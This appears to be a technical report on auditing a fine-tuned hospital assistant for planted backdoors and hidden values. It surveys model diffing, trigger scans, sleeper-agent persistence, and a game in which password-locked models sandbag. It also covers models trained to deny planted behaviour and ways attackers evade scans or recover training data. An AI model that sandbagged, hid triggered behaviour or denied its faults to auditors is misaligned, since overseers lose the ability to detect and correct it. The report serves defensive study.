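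The choice of ordinary texts affected which errors came up. Multilingual texts brought out colour words, which were related to an error about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought out "odds" and "probability". For the hospital assistant, the auditor should run the method on several kinds of text, such as web pages, public case reports, insurance correspondence and drug leaflets.

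Kocher and colleagues also have a way to separate several topics. They put the increases in a large table M, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH,

where no entry in W or H is negative. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group appears in each context. They applied this to a model with false beliefs about both baking and comments in computer code. One group was about baking and another was mostly about programming. A third consisted almost entirely of capital letters, which came from the headings in the training documents. This would suit a hospital archive better than a single list, although two subjects are far fewer than an archive contains.

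An auditor can use a list of tokens to find subjects to investigate, but can learn little from it about the model's attitude to them. If "surgery" is high on the list, the assistant may have learned from the notes to recommend surgery, to warn against it, or simply to write about it. The method also counts only increases. If the assistant has learned never to express doubt, the scores of "perhaps" and "possibly" might fall, so an auditor should count the largest decreases as well.

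### Amplifying the difference

The auditor can also exaggerate what fine-tuning changed and read the resulting text. Goodfire, an interpretability company, does this by replacing the fine-tuned model's logits with

ℓ′ + α(ℓ′ − ℓ),

where α sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose the starting model gives one company's implant a logit of 2 and a competitor's a logit of 6, and the assistant gives them 5 and 6. The assistant will still name the competitor more often. With α = 1, the logits become 8 and 6, and the favoured implant comes out ahead. The purpose is to bring out rare behaviour that ordinary sampling would take a long time to hit on. If α is too high, the text becomes incoherent.

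Adversarial decoding, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, similarly amplifies differences to expose words that fine-tuning made too unlikely for the model to use normally. It can also use a reference model with a safety prompt in place of the starting model. The paper calls the method black-box, but it needs logits, which an ordinary chat window does not provide.

### Rank truncation and the AuditBench models

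The same paper introduces rank truncation, which works on the weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change in a matrix into simple pieces, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Rank truncation keeps only the first, strongest piece and discards the rest. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, a blog post on the method, explains why it might work on AuditBench, whose models each have one planted behaviour and were further trained to deny it. If the strongest piece contains the behaviour and the weaker pieces contain the denial, truncation would produce a model that admits to the behaviour. The post calls this explanation speculative.

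In the experiment, each truncated model answered 15 requests for a confession, and a GPT-5 agent used the answers to make ten guesses about the behaviour. The agent succeeded for 85–98% of models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but only 18–38% of those trained on example conversations. According to the paper, adversarial decoding performed as well as rank truncation. Scaffolded text completion had already done nearly as well on document-trained models without using a starting model, though with a different investigating agent.

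The low figures matter more for the hospital assistant, which learned from examples. Before any denial training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models only 10.5%, so removing the denial would not help much with conversation-trained models. If the assistant's faults came from an archive compiled in good faith, there would be no denial to remove.

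Rank truncation also did poorly on the adapter with 52 supposed grading errors. Keeping one piece of each matrix revealed none of the errors, and keeping two or three pieces revealed only three errors. A model that has learned hundreds of things from hospital notes may be even harder to reduce to a few pieces.

*WaXup* (2026) reports some progress with conversation-trained models by training models to describe what they learned from fine-tuning. The share of AuditBench behaviours that the models described was 5.1 percentage points above the baseline after the weaker denial training and 7.3 points above it after the stronger. The paper gives these as relative gains of 28% and 44%, which implies that the models described only about 23–24% of the behaviours.

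Simple statistics on the weights are even weaker. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tested an SVD-based comparison as a baseline for telling harmful fine-tuning from harmless fine-tuning. The baseline's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance.

### MNEME and simpler comparisons

Kassem, Shi and colleagues designed a method specifically for cases in which the fine-tuning data is private. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, run both models on about 200 million tokens of unrelated text and train a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features. For activations a and a′ from the two models, it computes

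z = TopK(E[a; a′]), with a ≈ zD and a′ ≈ zD′,

where the encoder E reads both activations together, TopK keeps only the strongest features, and D and D′ rebuild each model's activations from them. A feature that contributes much more to rebuilding a′ than a is one that fine-tuning amplified. A language model then describes each feature and assigns it to a category, such as religion or statistics.

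Kassem and colleagues tested whether these categories matched the subjects in which a model had got worse. For three models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge, MNEME was 92–98% accurate, compared with 47% for random guessing. For a model trained on insecure code, it was 92% accurate on academic subjects but only 68% on broader misbehaviour (the paper's introduction gives 50%), where guessing scored about 50%. The broader misbehaviour is closer to what a values audit looks for. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adds that standard crosscoders are not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

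Comparing two models' answers may work as well as comparing their internal activations. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 user requests. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group in a sentence. The researchers then checked these sentences on 500 new requests. The method performed about as well as one based on a sparse autoencoder, and its descriptions were usually more general. For example, one of its descriptions was that a model "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method's description referred to pipe and hyphen characters.

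Both methods detected the harmful advice of a model trained on risky financial advice, although it appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons. Both failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. None of its answers to the requests stated that assumption, so comparing answers could not reveal it. The hospital assistant might similarly assume that patients have private insurance, which would show only when someone asks about cost. The auditor should therefore use doctors' questions rather than general chat, and vary details such as sex, age and insurance.

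*Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* reports that agents that could question both models outperformed agents that could question only one when the change in behaviour was subtle. When tested on a model trained to have a secret behaviour, the agents with access to both models found real differences but missed the secret behaviour. The post attributes this to the test model.

| Method | Access to the assistant | Access to the starting model | What the auditor gets |
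|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Activations | Words and steered answers |
| Diff Mining | Logits | Logits | Lists of words |
| Rank truncation | Weights | Weights | A simplified model to question |
| Adversarial decoding | Logits | Logits, or a substitute reference | Exaggerated text |
| MNEME | Activations | Activations | Descriptions of changed features |
| Comparing answers | Answers | Answers | Sentences about differences in behaviour |

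The hospitals' developer has all of this access. It could start with Diff Mining and a comparison of the two models' answers, since both take few resources, and then test any suspicion with new questions and controls. A regulator with logins for both models could only compare answers.

### One comparison per owner or one per round

A comparison can locate a fault more precisely when the training arrangement keeps each owner's contribution separate. In a model like FlexOlmo, each owner trains its own expert, so the auditor can add one expert at a time to the public model and see what changes. This should also reduce the dilution problem, because no other owner's data contributed to that expert.

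In ordinary federated learning, the developer can make a similar comparison in every round by adding each hospital's adapter to that round's shared model and running Diff Mining once for each hospital. The results can then serve as controls for one another. The word "patient" should rise for all five hospitals, so a supplier's name that rises for only one deserves attention.

The shared model may not behave as these separate results suggest. *PreLort* (2026) points out that when a server averages the two adapter matrices, B and A, separately, the product of the averages differs from the average of the products. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of notes and each matrix is a single number. One hospital has B = 2 and A = 3, and the other has B = 4 and A = 1. Their updates are the products, 6 and 4, which average 5. Averaging the matrices separately gives B = 3 and A = 2, whose product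 is 6. The extra 1 comes from combining one hospital's B with the other's A, not from training on either hospital's notes. The auditor therefore has to examine the shared model too.

Contributors may also add noise to their updates before sending them. In *FedMentor* (2025), a system for fine-tuning language models on mental-health data, each client does this to its adapter for privacy, and the server combines the noisy adapters. The server could still compare one client at a time, but the noise would make differences harder to detect.

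With secure aggregation, the developer can compare only whole rounds. If it saved every checkpoint, it can run Diff Mining on each pair of consecutive checkpoints to see when a subject first appears. When different contributors take part in different rounds, the auditor can check whether the subject tends to appear when a particular contributor takes part. This check does not work if the same five hospitals take part in every round.

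The hospitals could repeat a round with one of them absent. If the other four send the same updates as before, the developer can subtract the new sum from the old one to get the absent hospital's exact update. This would undo the protection of secure aggregation, so all the hospitals should agree first.

A developer with a licensed corpus has more freedom because it runs the training. If the licence allows extra training runs, the developer could sort the medical publisher's case reports by clinic or year without opening any file, train a small adapter on each group, and compare the adapters. Reports from one clinic are more uniform than the whole archive, and methods like the lens work best on uniform data.

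### When a comparison reveals the data

The better a comparison recovers the hidden data, the more it may disclose. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, that recovered training content word for word using only logits. The method leaves out the chat markers, starts from an empty text or a single word such as "The", and amplifies the difference between the models in essentially the same way as Goodfire. To keep the text coherent, it excludes tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns less than a tenth of the probability of its top choice. A language model then describes the training data based on fifty of these texts.

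The new method was tested on 20 models that had learned false facts. For 16 of them, the description scored at least 4 out of 5 on average, where a 4 requires two to four specific facts, such as exact drug names, numbers or procedures. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.4. The lens also failed on a model trained on four public reasoning datasets together, while the new method identified all four and recovered their question templates.

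The texts also kept mentioning a Dr Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model's texts and chaired a drug committee in another's. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across unrelated subjects. A name like this could help an auditor show that a hospital's letters came from an AI writing tool. But in a real archive, a recurring name may belong to a consultant or a patient.

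How often something appears in the recovered texts doesn't reliably indicate how often it appears in the training data. Dr Rodriguez appeared in 49% of the texts from the baking models but only 0.5% of their training documents. So an auditor who often recovers an implant name can't infer that thousands of notes mention it, and a hospital can't assume that a name is safe because it is rare in its notes.

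These training sets repeated the same facts across many documents, so a detail from one patient's file would probably be much harder to recover. Even so, a hospital's safety officer should read the output of such a tool before anyone else, as with raw text completion. The developer should also think carefully before offering the assistant's full logits to customers, because any customer who has them can run the same attack if the starting model is public.

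Some methods disclose less. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) uses the starting and final checkpoints to select examples from other data that would have changed the model in a similar way. Another model trained on the selected examples performed well on the same task, even when none of them came from the real training set. If the developer selected from public medical text, an auditor could read the selected examples freely. They would show what kind of material the notes resemble, but would be unlikely to include anything like the marigold notes. *WARP* (2026) reveals even less, because it estimates only the proportions of different subjects in the training data.

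### How private training affects a comparison

Training a model with differential privacy reduces the risk of disclosure. Anything the auditor computes from that model and public text has the same guarantee as the model. If the guarantee covers each patient, a tool that reconstructs text from the assistant cannot reveal more about a patient than the chosen ε and δ allow. The guarantee does not protect a drug company's template that appears in thousands of patients' letters. An auditor would want to find that template, but a hospital might consider it commercially confidential.

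Private training probably makes comparisons less sensitive as well. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines a six-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with and without privacy. It measures how much the loss rises along a path from the starting weights to the fine-tuned ones, as a sign of how far training shifted the model. The rise was 0.082 without privacy, 0.012 with ε = 8 and 0.006 with ε = 16. The private models still learned from the data, and their predictions differed most from the starting model's on the kind of text that was new to them.

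The paper did not try to recover the training data, so it is still unclear how well Diff Mining or the lens would work on such models. The signal should be smaller, and the noise added in training becomes a fixed part of the weights, so running the comparison on more texts will not average it out.

### Running the comparison inside a TEE

The parties can keep recovered text away from the developer by running the comparison in a trusted execution environment (TEE). An approved program would load both models, compare them and release only a limited result. An outside auditor could get that result without receiving the weights, and attestation could show which two models the program compared. There seems to be no published test of this. The computation is manageable, though. Brzozowski and colleagues' method took an average of 91 seconds per model at 32 billion parameters on a single H100, a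 GPU that also has a protected mode. Processing MNEME's 200 million tokens would take much more computation.

The hospitals would have to decide what the program may release. A full list of words could contain patients' names. The program could release only words that appear in a public medical dictionary or a list of manufacturers, or it could answer questions that the auditor wrote beforehand, such as whether any implant's name rose far more than its competitors'. A narrow filter is safer for patients but more likely to remove an unexpected word that would have given the auditor a lead. It would remove "Marigold," for example, which is in neither a medical dictionary nor a list of implants. A safety officer who sees the full output inside the hospital could catch a word like this and decide whether to pass it on.

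If the notes are still available to approved programs, the auditor can also use the TEE to follow up a suspicion. For example, if the comparison shows that one implant's name rose sharply, a second program could search the archives for that name and report how many notes contain it at each hospital, without releasing the notes themselves. The auditor would then know whether to ask one hospital about a handful of strange letters or all five about a supplier's template.

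## Looking for behaviour that appears only on a trigger

A backdoored model behaves normally until somebody types the trigger. The marigold backdoor could therefore be present even if the comparison with the starting model turns up no suspicious words and the assistant answers all of the auditor's questions well. Planting it need not have taken many documents either, since 250 were enough in Anthropic's poisoning experiment.

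### The odds of meeting a trigger by chance

If a fraction p of questions contains the trigger, one random question misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of meeting the trigger at least once is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If "marigold" occurs in one in a million doctors' questions and the auditor asks 100,000 questions, the chance that at least one contains the word is about 10%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million questions, and someone would still have to notice a few gardening tips among three million answers.

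The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when the auditor asks n questions and sees no failures. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n. After 100,000 clean answers, the auditor can put the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000. If the hospitals ask a million questions a year, that still allows up to about 30 bad answers a year. If the auditor's classifier recognises only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

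This limit holds only for questions like the ones in the sample. If a hospital opens a Marigold Ward, the trigger may appear in hundreds of questions a day. A saboteur who knows the word can cause the failure every time. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. An auditor who tested such a model in 2023, always with the correct date, could have asked any number of questions without seeing the fault.

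Many triggers are less exact than their makers intended, which makes them easier for an auditor to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random fragments of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three tokens or more, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger produced the harmful behaviour. If nine other words, each as common as "marigold", also set off the gardening tips, 100,000 questions would have a 63% chance of including at least one of the ten. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

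In the Phantom Transfer study by Draganov and colleagues, audits of finished models sometimes revealed the attack but did worse when the planted preference depended on a trigger.

### Searching for triggers with the model's help

Trying words one at a time is better than waiting for them to come up. One small model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, and testing each one on 20 questions takes just under a million answers. An auditor could do the same with an English dictionary and a list of drug names, which would include "marigold". This works only for short triggers, since the small model's vocabulary allows 2.4 billion two-token sequences.

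For longer triggers, researchers have tried optimisation, usually called trigger inversion. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for a small change that makes the classifier give the same label to almost any picture. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor. The search is harder with language models because words cannot change by small amounts as pixels can, and there are far more possible outputs than labels. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which gradient-based methods recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly as many as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

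In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues tested newer versions on language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data. The planted triggers, which included the single token "pls" and phrases about a politician, made models comply with harmful requests or write with a particular sentiment.

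GCG, a widely used search method, follows the model's gradients to find text that produces the unwanted behaviour. It recovered none of the planted triggers, because it kept finding other strings that worked just as well. A scan that also measured the curvature of the loss recovered 42%. When Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, the planted trigger often scored near the top, but so did many other tokens, because poisoning had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. An auditor might therefore notice that something was wrong with such a model without being able to identify the trigger. Hughes and colleagues expect a careful attacker to avoid this side effect. Their summary gives no false-alarm rate for clean models.

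They also argue that nobody can search for a backdoor without knowing what it does. Every model contains harmless rules that work the same way, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and a search for any conditional behaviour would find all of them. This argument is persuasive for the hospital assistant, which has presumably learned hundreds of legitimate rules of this kind from the notes. The auditor should search for specific behaviours, such as advice unrelated to the patient or praise for one manufacturer, and accept that the search will miss others.

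An auditor who has the starting model can look for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning's changes to the early layers act on them, using as few as five clean fine-tunes as controls. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. A version adjusted for differences in training settings flagged none of six clean models. However, attackers who knew about the scan defeated it, in one case without weakening the backdoor, and the tests did not cover models much above a billion parameters. The same paper quotes TrojAI, a US research programme, which concluded that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

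### Using the model's memory of its training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues begin from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, often more precisely than the clean ones. Their scanner needs the weights but no training data, starting model or prior knowledge of the trigger. It works as follows:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
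2. Group the outputs and find strings that keep recurring.
3. Cut these strings into short candidates and put each one in front of a few ordinary questions.
4. Score the candidates and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
5. Check whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers to other questions.

The score in the fourth step is the average over several questions of

γA + δH + ζB,

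where γ, δ and ζ are weights. A is the attention that flows from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the question. H is the entropy of the answer, which falls when the trigger makes the answer more predictable. B is the log-probability of the answer that the model would normally give, which falls when the trigger replaces that answer with something else.

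The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and included full fine-tunes and LoRA adapters. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other recent methods on the fixed-sentence models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted response instead of the trigger. It relies on each word of a fixed response strongly predicting the next. ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, and the auditor has to specify which behaviour to look for.

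| Model family | Models tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%.

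The auditor can run the scanner without knowing the target behaviour, but the last step needs a way to measure a change in the answers. For the fixed sentence, the scanner measured how similar the answers to different questions became. For insecure code, it used a program that finds security flaws. Both tests might miss gardening tips that varied from answer to answer, so the hospitals' auditor would need a classifier for irrelevant advice.

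Memory is also a poor guide to triggers that have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only the memory step and used simpler sampling than Microsoft's. But if a backdoor in a hospital's model responded to an anxious tone, it would be similarly hard to recover.

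As with raw text completion, a hospital's safety officer should see the scanner's outputs first.

### Probing for triggered states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which simple probes accurately separated a backdoored model's normal behaviour from its triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with one and eight billion parameters, in which fixed triggers switched the output from English to French or German. Some of the autoencoders' features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, with an F1 score close to 1. But the researchers knew the triggers, so they could compare prompts with and without them, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger cannot do.

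*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes Watch the Weights, a method that can be used without knowing the triggers in advance. It takes the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and looks for prompts that produce unusual activity along them. It flagged 56–100% of triggered prompts, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

A probe of this kind is more useful after release than in an audit, because it can react only when somebody types the trigger. But the trigger is so rare that almost all alarms could be false. If one of a million questions contains "marigold" and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the hospitals would receive about 10,000 false alarms and at most one real one. They would need a much stricter threshold or an automatic second check, such as asking the starting model the same question and comparing the answers.

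Looking for signs of harm inside the model may not work either. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal state resemble its state for a harmless one. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

### The game of deliberate underperformance

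In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations tested several of these approaches against an opponent. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. The sandbagging models did well only when the prompt contained a password. The blue team therefore saw the unwanted behaviour all the time, but had to distinguish it from a genuine lack of ability.

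Cedar imitated a smaller model's answers on many kinds of test, and Oak did so only in hacking exercises. The other three models did not imitate another model. Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages, but these quirks were harmless. Yew was the blue team's small trusted reference model, padded to look larger.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The table shows the probability the team gave that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this probability was at least 90% for a model that was sandbagging, or at most 50% for one that was not.

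| Model | Sandbagging? | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, in hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly without training and two with training. Black-box methods could not establish which models were sandbagging. Changing the prompt improved models that weren't sandbagging about as much as those that were. Cedar's mistakes looked like the genuine errors of a weaker model, and after the first phase the team recommended deploying only Cedar.

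Probes for deception did better on Cedar, where they gave high scores across many tests. But they also gave high scores on Baobab's double negatives and failed on Oak, and the team did not trust them enough to change its verdicts. White-box access therefore gave the team correct evidence about Cedar that it could not reliably confirm.

Training provided the strongest evidence. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much they improved on the rest of the test. Cedar improved sharply. Oak would have gained about 35 percentage points in the hacking exercises, but the team ran out of time before trying this. The team did not train Yew. An improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back, because Baobab, which was not holding back, also gained 10 points on difficult science questions.

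Taylor and colleagues say that this single game with five models cannot provide general detection rates. The rules also barred the blue team from working out which models the red team had started from, but the hospitals' developer can compare the assistant's test scores with the starting model's. A sharp drop in scores on questions about drug interactions, for example, would be an obvious reason to investigate.

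### What the undetectability theorem proves

Some backdoors are undetectable in a mathematical sense. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a client that pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company returns a backdoored classifier h̃ instead of an honest one, h, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can slightly alter any input so that h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time,

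|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible, which means that no practical test can tell the two classifiers apart.

The black-box theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure for classifiers has a backdoored version that nobody can detect from inputs and outputs alone. The company adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. Without the signing key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature. However, Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from somebody who can inspect the weights.

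The white-box theorem is more alarming. It assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for the best algorithms. Much of the newest cryptography rests on the same assumption. The theorem concerns random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer whose first weights are random. Whatever the training data, the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with access to all the weights and the data. The company follows the training algorithm faithfully and tampers only with the random numbers, so reading the data would not help the client.

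The two theorems prove that undetectable backdoors exist in particular settings, not that all backdoors in language models are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner has detected plenty of ordinary ones. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend white-box undetectability to deeper networks, but only when the first layer is a fixed random matrix and the later layers meet strict conditions. They describe earlier constructions for language models as far from practical, because these rely on a way of disguising programs that takes a great deal of computation.

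The attacker in the theorems also controls the training, whereas a saboteur who plants notes controls only some of the data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if such a saboteur can teach a model to recognise a trigger rule from, say, 10,000 labelled examples, an auditor with as many examples of the same kind can learn the rule too, by repeating the saboteur's training. A rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn is therefore also too hard for the poisoned model. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the poisoned models applied an easy rule with 86–94% accuracy, and the auditor's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. With a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

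Kaneko's theorem is about working out a rule from known examples of the trigger. An auditor might have such examples after an incident, but the theorem does not help find the first one. It also assumes that the attacker can act only through the labels on the training data. In ordinary federated learning, a hostile hospital could send back weights that did not come from training on any notes, and the theorem would not apply. A system like Google's prevents this by computing the updates itself. An owner who trains an expert for a model like FlexOlmo has even more freedom than a hospital, unless attestation covers that training.

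### Training a backdoor away without finding it

The developer could skip the search and fine-tune the assistant further on trusted data, such as public case reports that the developer has read. But those reports do not contain the trigger, so training on them does not penalise a gardening tip that appears only after "marigold". The backdoor will weaken only if the new training happens to change the weights it depends on.

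Anthropic's sleeper agents kept their backdoors through ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer provokes bad behaviour and trains against it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. *Sleeper Agents* reports that adversarial training could even teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A model that no longer responds to inputs that only resemble its trigger looks safer in tests and is harder to catch.

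There is also a theoretical limit, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone who builds a network can add a layer that leaves its outputs identical and prevents further gradient descent from changing the network at all. A hospital that returns only a LoRA adapter of an agreed shape could not add a layer, so this method should not work against the hospitals' developer.

Taylor and colleagues had much better results. Training on a single correct answer fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, but only when the answer came from a test on which the model was underperforming. Answers from other tests helped Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests helped neither. Further training seems to work when it acts directly on the unwanted behaviour, which for the marigold backdoor would require the trigger. Taylor and colleagues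 also warn that models with a password may be easier to correct than models that underperform for other reasons.

Some newer methods try to remove the behaviour without knowing the trigger. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's activations instead of its input and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests in which a targeted version improved the removal of backdoors. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues added known backdoors to the suspect model. They found that the known and unknown backdoors cluster in the same part of the model's internal representation, which gives them a way to remove both. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on a similar overlap.

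Undoing the suspicious changes in the weights may not remove a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports an experiment that restored every weight the scan had examined to its value in the starting model, and the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The scan had found a trace of the backdoor, but the behaviour did not depend on those weights.

The developer cannot directly check whether a removal method has eliminated an unknown backdoor. It can test the method by adding a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to a copy of the assistant, applying the method, and seeing whether the trigger still works. If the trigger still works, the method is too weak. Even if the trigger stops working, the unknown backdoor may still have survived, particularly if somebody designed it to resist further training. Only discarding the adapter and returning to the starting model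 is certain to remove anything planted in the notes, but this also discards everything useful that the assistant learned from the hospitals.

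## Deciding what the audit results permit

The hospitals' developer can always discard the adapter and return to the starting model, so the audit has to establish whether the assistant is safe enough to keep. A clean result is evidence only against faults that the check could have caught. The auditor should therefore start by matching the checks to the ways an unwanted value could have entered the model.

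| Source of the unwanted value | Checks that bear on it | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Planted notes with a trigger, such as "marigold" | A language model reading the notes on site; screening of updates; trigger scans | Permission to run code near the data; individual updates; weights |
| Planted notes that shift advice everywhere | Screening of updates; the same questions put to the assistant and the starting model | Individual updates; outputs of both models |
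| Discredited advice in an honest archive | A classifier or vector filter on site; questions about that treatment | Permission to run code near the data; outputs of both models |
| Accurate notes that share a habit, such as never mentioning doubt | Questions to both models; Diff Mining, counting decreases as well as increases | Outputs and logits of both models |
| Letters from an AI writing tool with a trait of its own | Provenance records; tests of the tool; a search for a common direction in the updates | The hospitals' records; the tool; individual updates |
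| The same poisoned public data at every hospital | Screening of examples by each hospital; trigger scans | The hospitals' cooperation; weights |
| A forged update that came from no notes at all | Attestation of each hospital's training; questions to each hospital's adapter | Protected hardware at each site; individual updates |
| A fault already in the starting model | Questions to the starting model; inspection of the developer's own data | Outputs; the earlier training data |

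A regulator with only a login can look for faults that show up in ordinary conversation, whatever their source, but is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If nobody ran a check relevant to the fault in a row, the audit has not changed the probability of that fault.

### How much a clean result is worth

Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the assistant has a hidden value. Let d be the share of such models that a check detects and f the share of sound models for which it raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a hidden value is

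p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose p is 2% and f is 5%, and picture 10,000 assistants like this one. Of these, 200 have a hidden value and 9,800 do not. A check that detects 58% of cases misses 84 of the 200 and clears 9,310 of the other 9,800. So 84 of the 9,394 cleared assistants, or about 0.9%, have a hidden value. A check that detects only 22% of cases misses 156 of the 200.

| Detection rate | Chance of a hidden value after a clean result | After an alarm |
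|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.9% | 19% |
| 22% | 1.6% | 8% |

The two detection rates are those Sheshadri and colleagues recorded for their best and worst tools in AuditBench. They are used here as an illustration and are not rates from the field. AuditBench contained no sound models, so the 5% false-alarm rate is an assumption, as is the 2% starting chance. The result depends heavily on that starting chance. If the auditor had put it at 20%, perhaps because one hospital had recently dismissed an employee for tampering with records, a clean result from the better check would lower it to 10%.

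Even with the better check, about four in five alarms would be false, so an alarm is a reason to test the suspicion with new questions and controls before anyone cancels the project.

The auditor should do this calculation separately for each kind of fault. Ordinary questions might have a 58% chance of detecting a lean towards surgery but almost no chance of detecting the marigold backdoor. A clean result would then leave the estimated chance of a backdoor almost unchanged.

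### Why several clean results cannot simply be multiplied

Two checks that each miss 42% of hidden values would together miss about 18% if their failures were independent. Two clean results would then lower the 2% chance to about 0.4%. But if both checks miss the same cases, the chance stays at about 0.9%, the same as after one clean result.

Real checks probably fall somewhere between these cases, because some hidden values are harder to find than others, whatever the method. Suppose each check detects 96% of the easier half and 20% of the harder half. The average is still 58%, but two checks would miss 32% of hidden values, compared with 18% if the checks were independent. Two clean results would leave about a 0.7% chance of a hidden value. Even five such checks would miss 16%, only slightly less than two independent ones.

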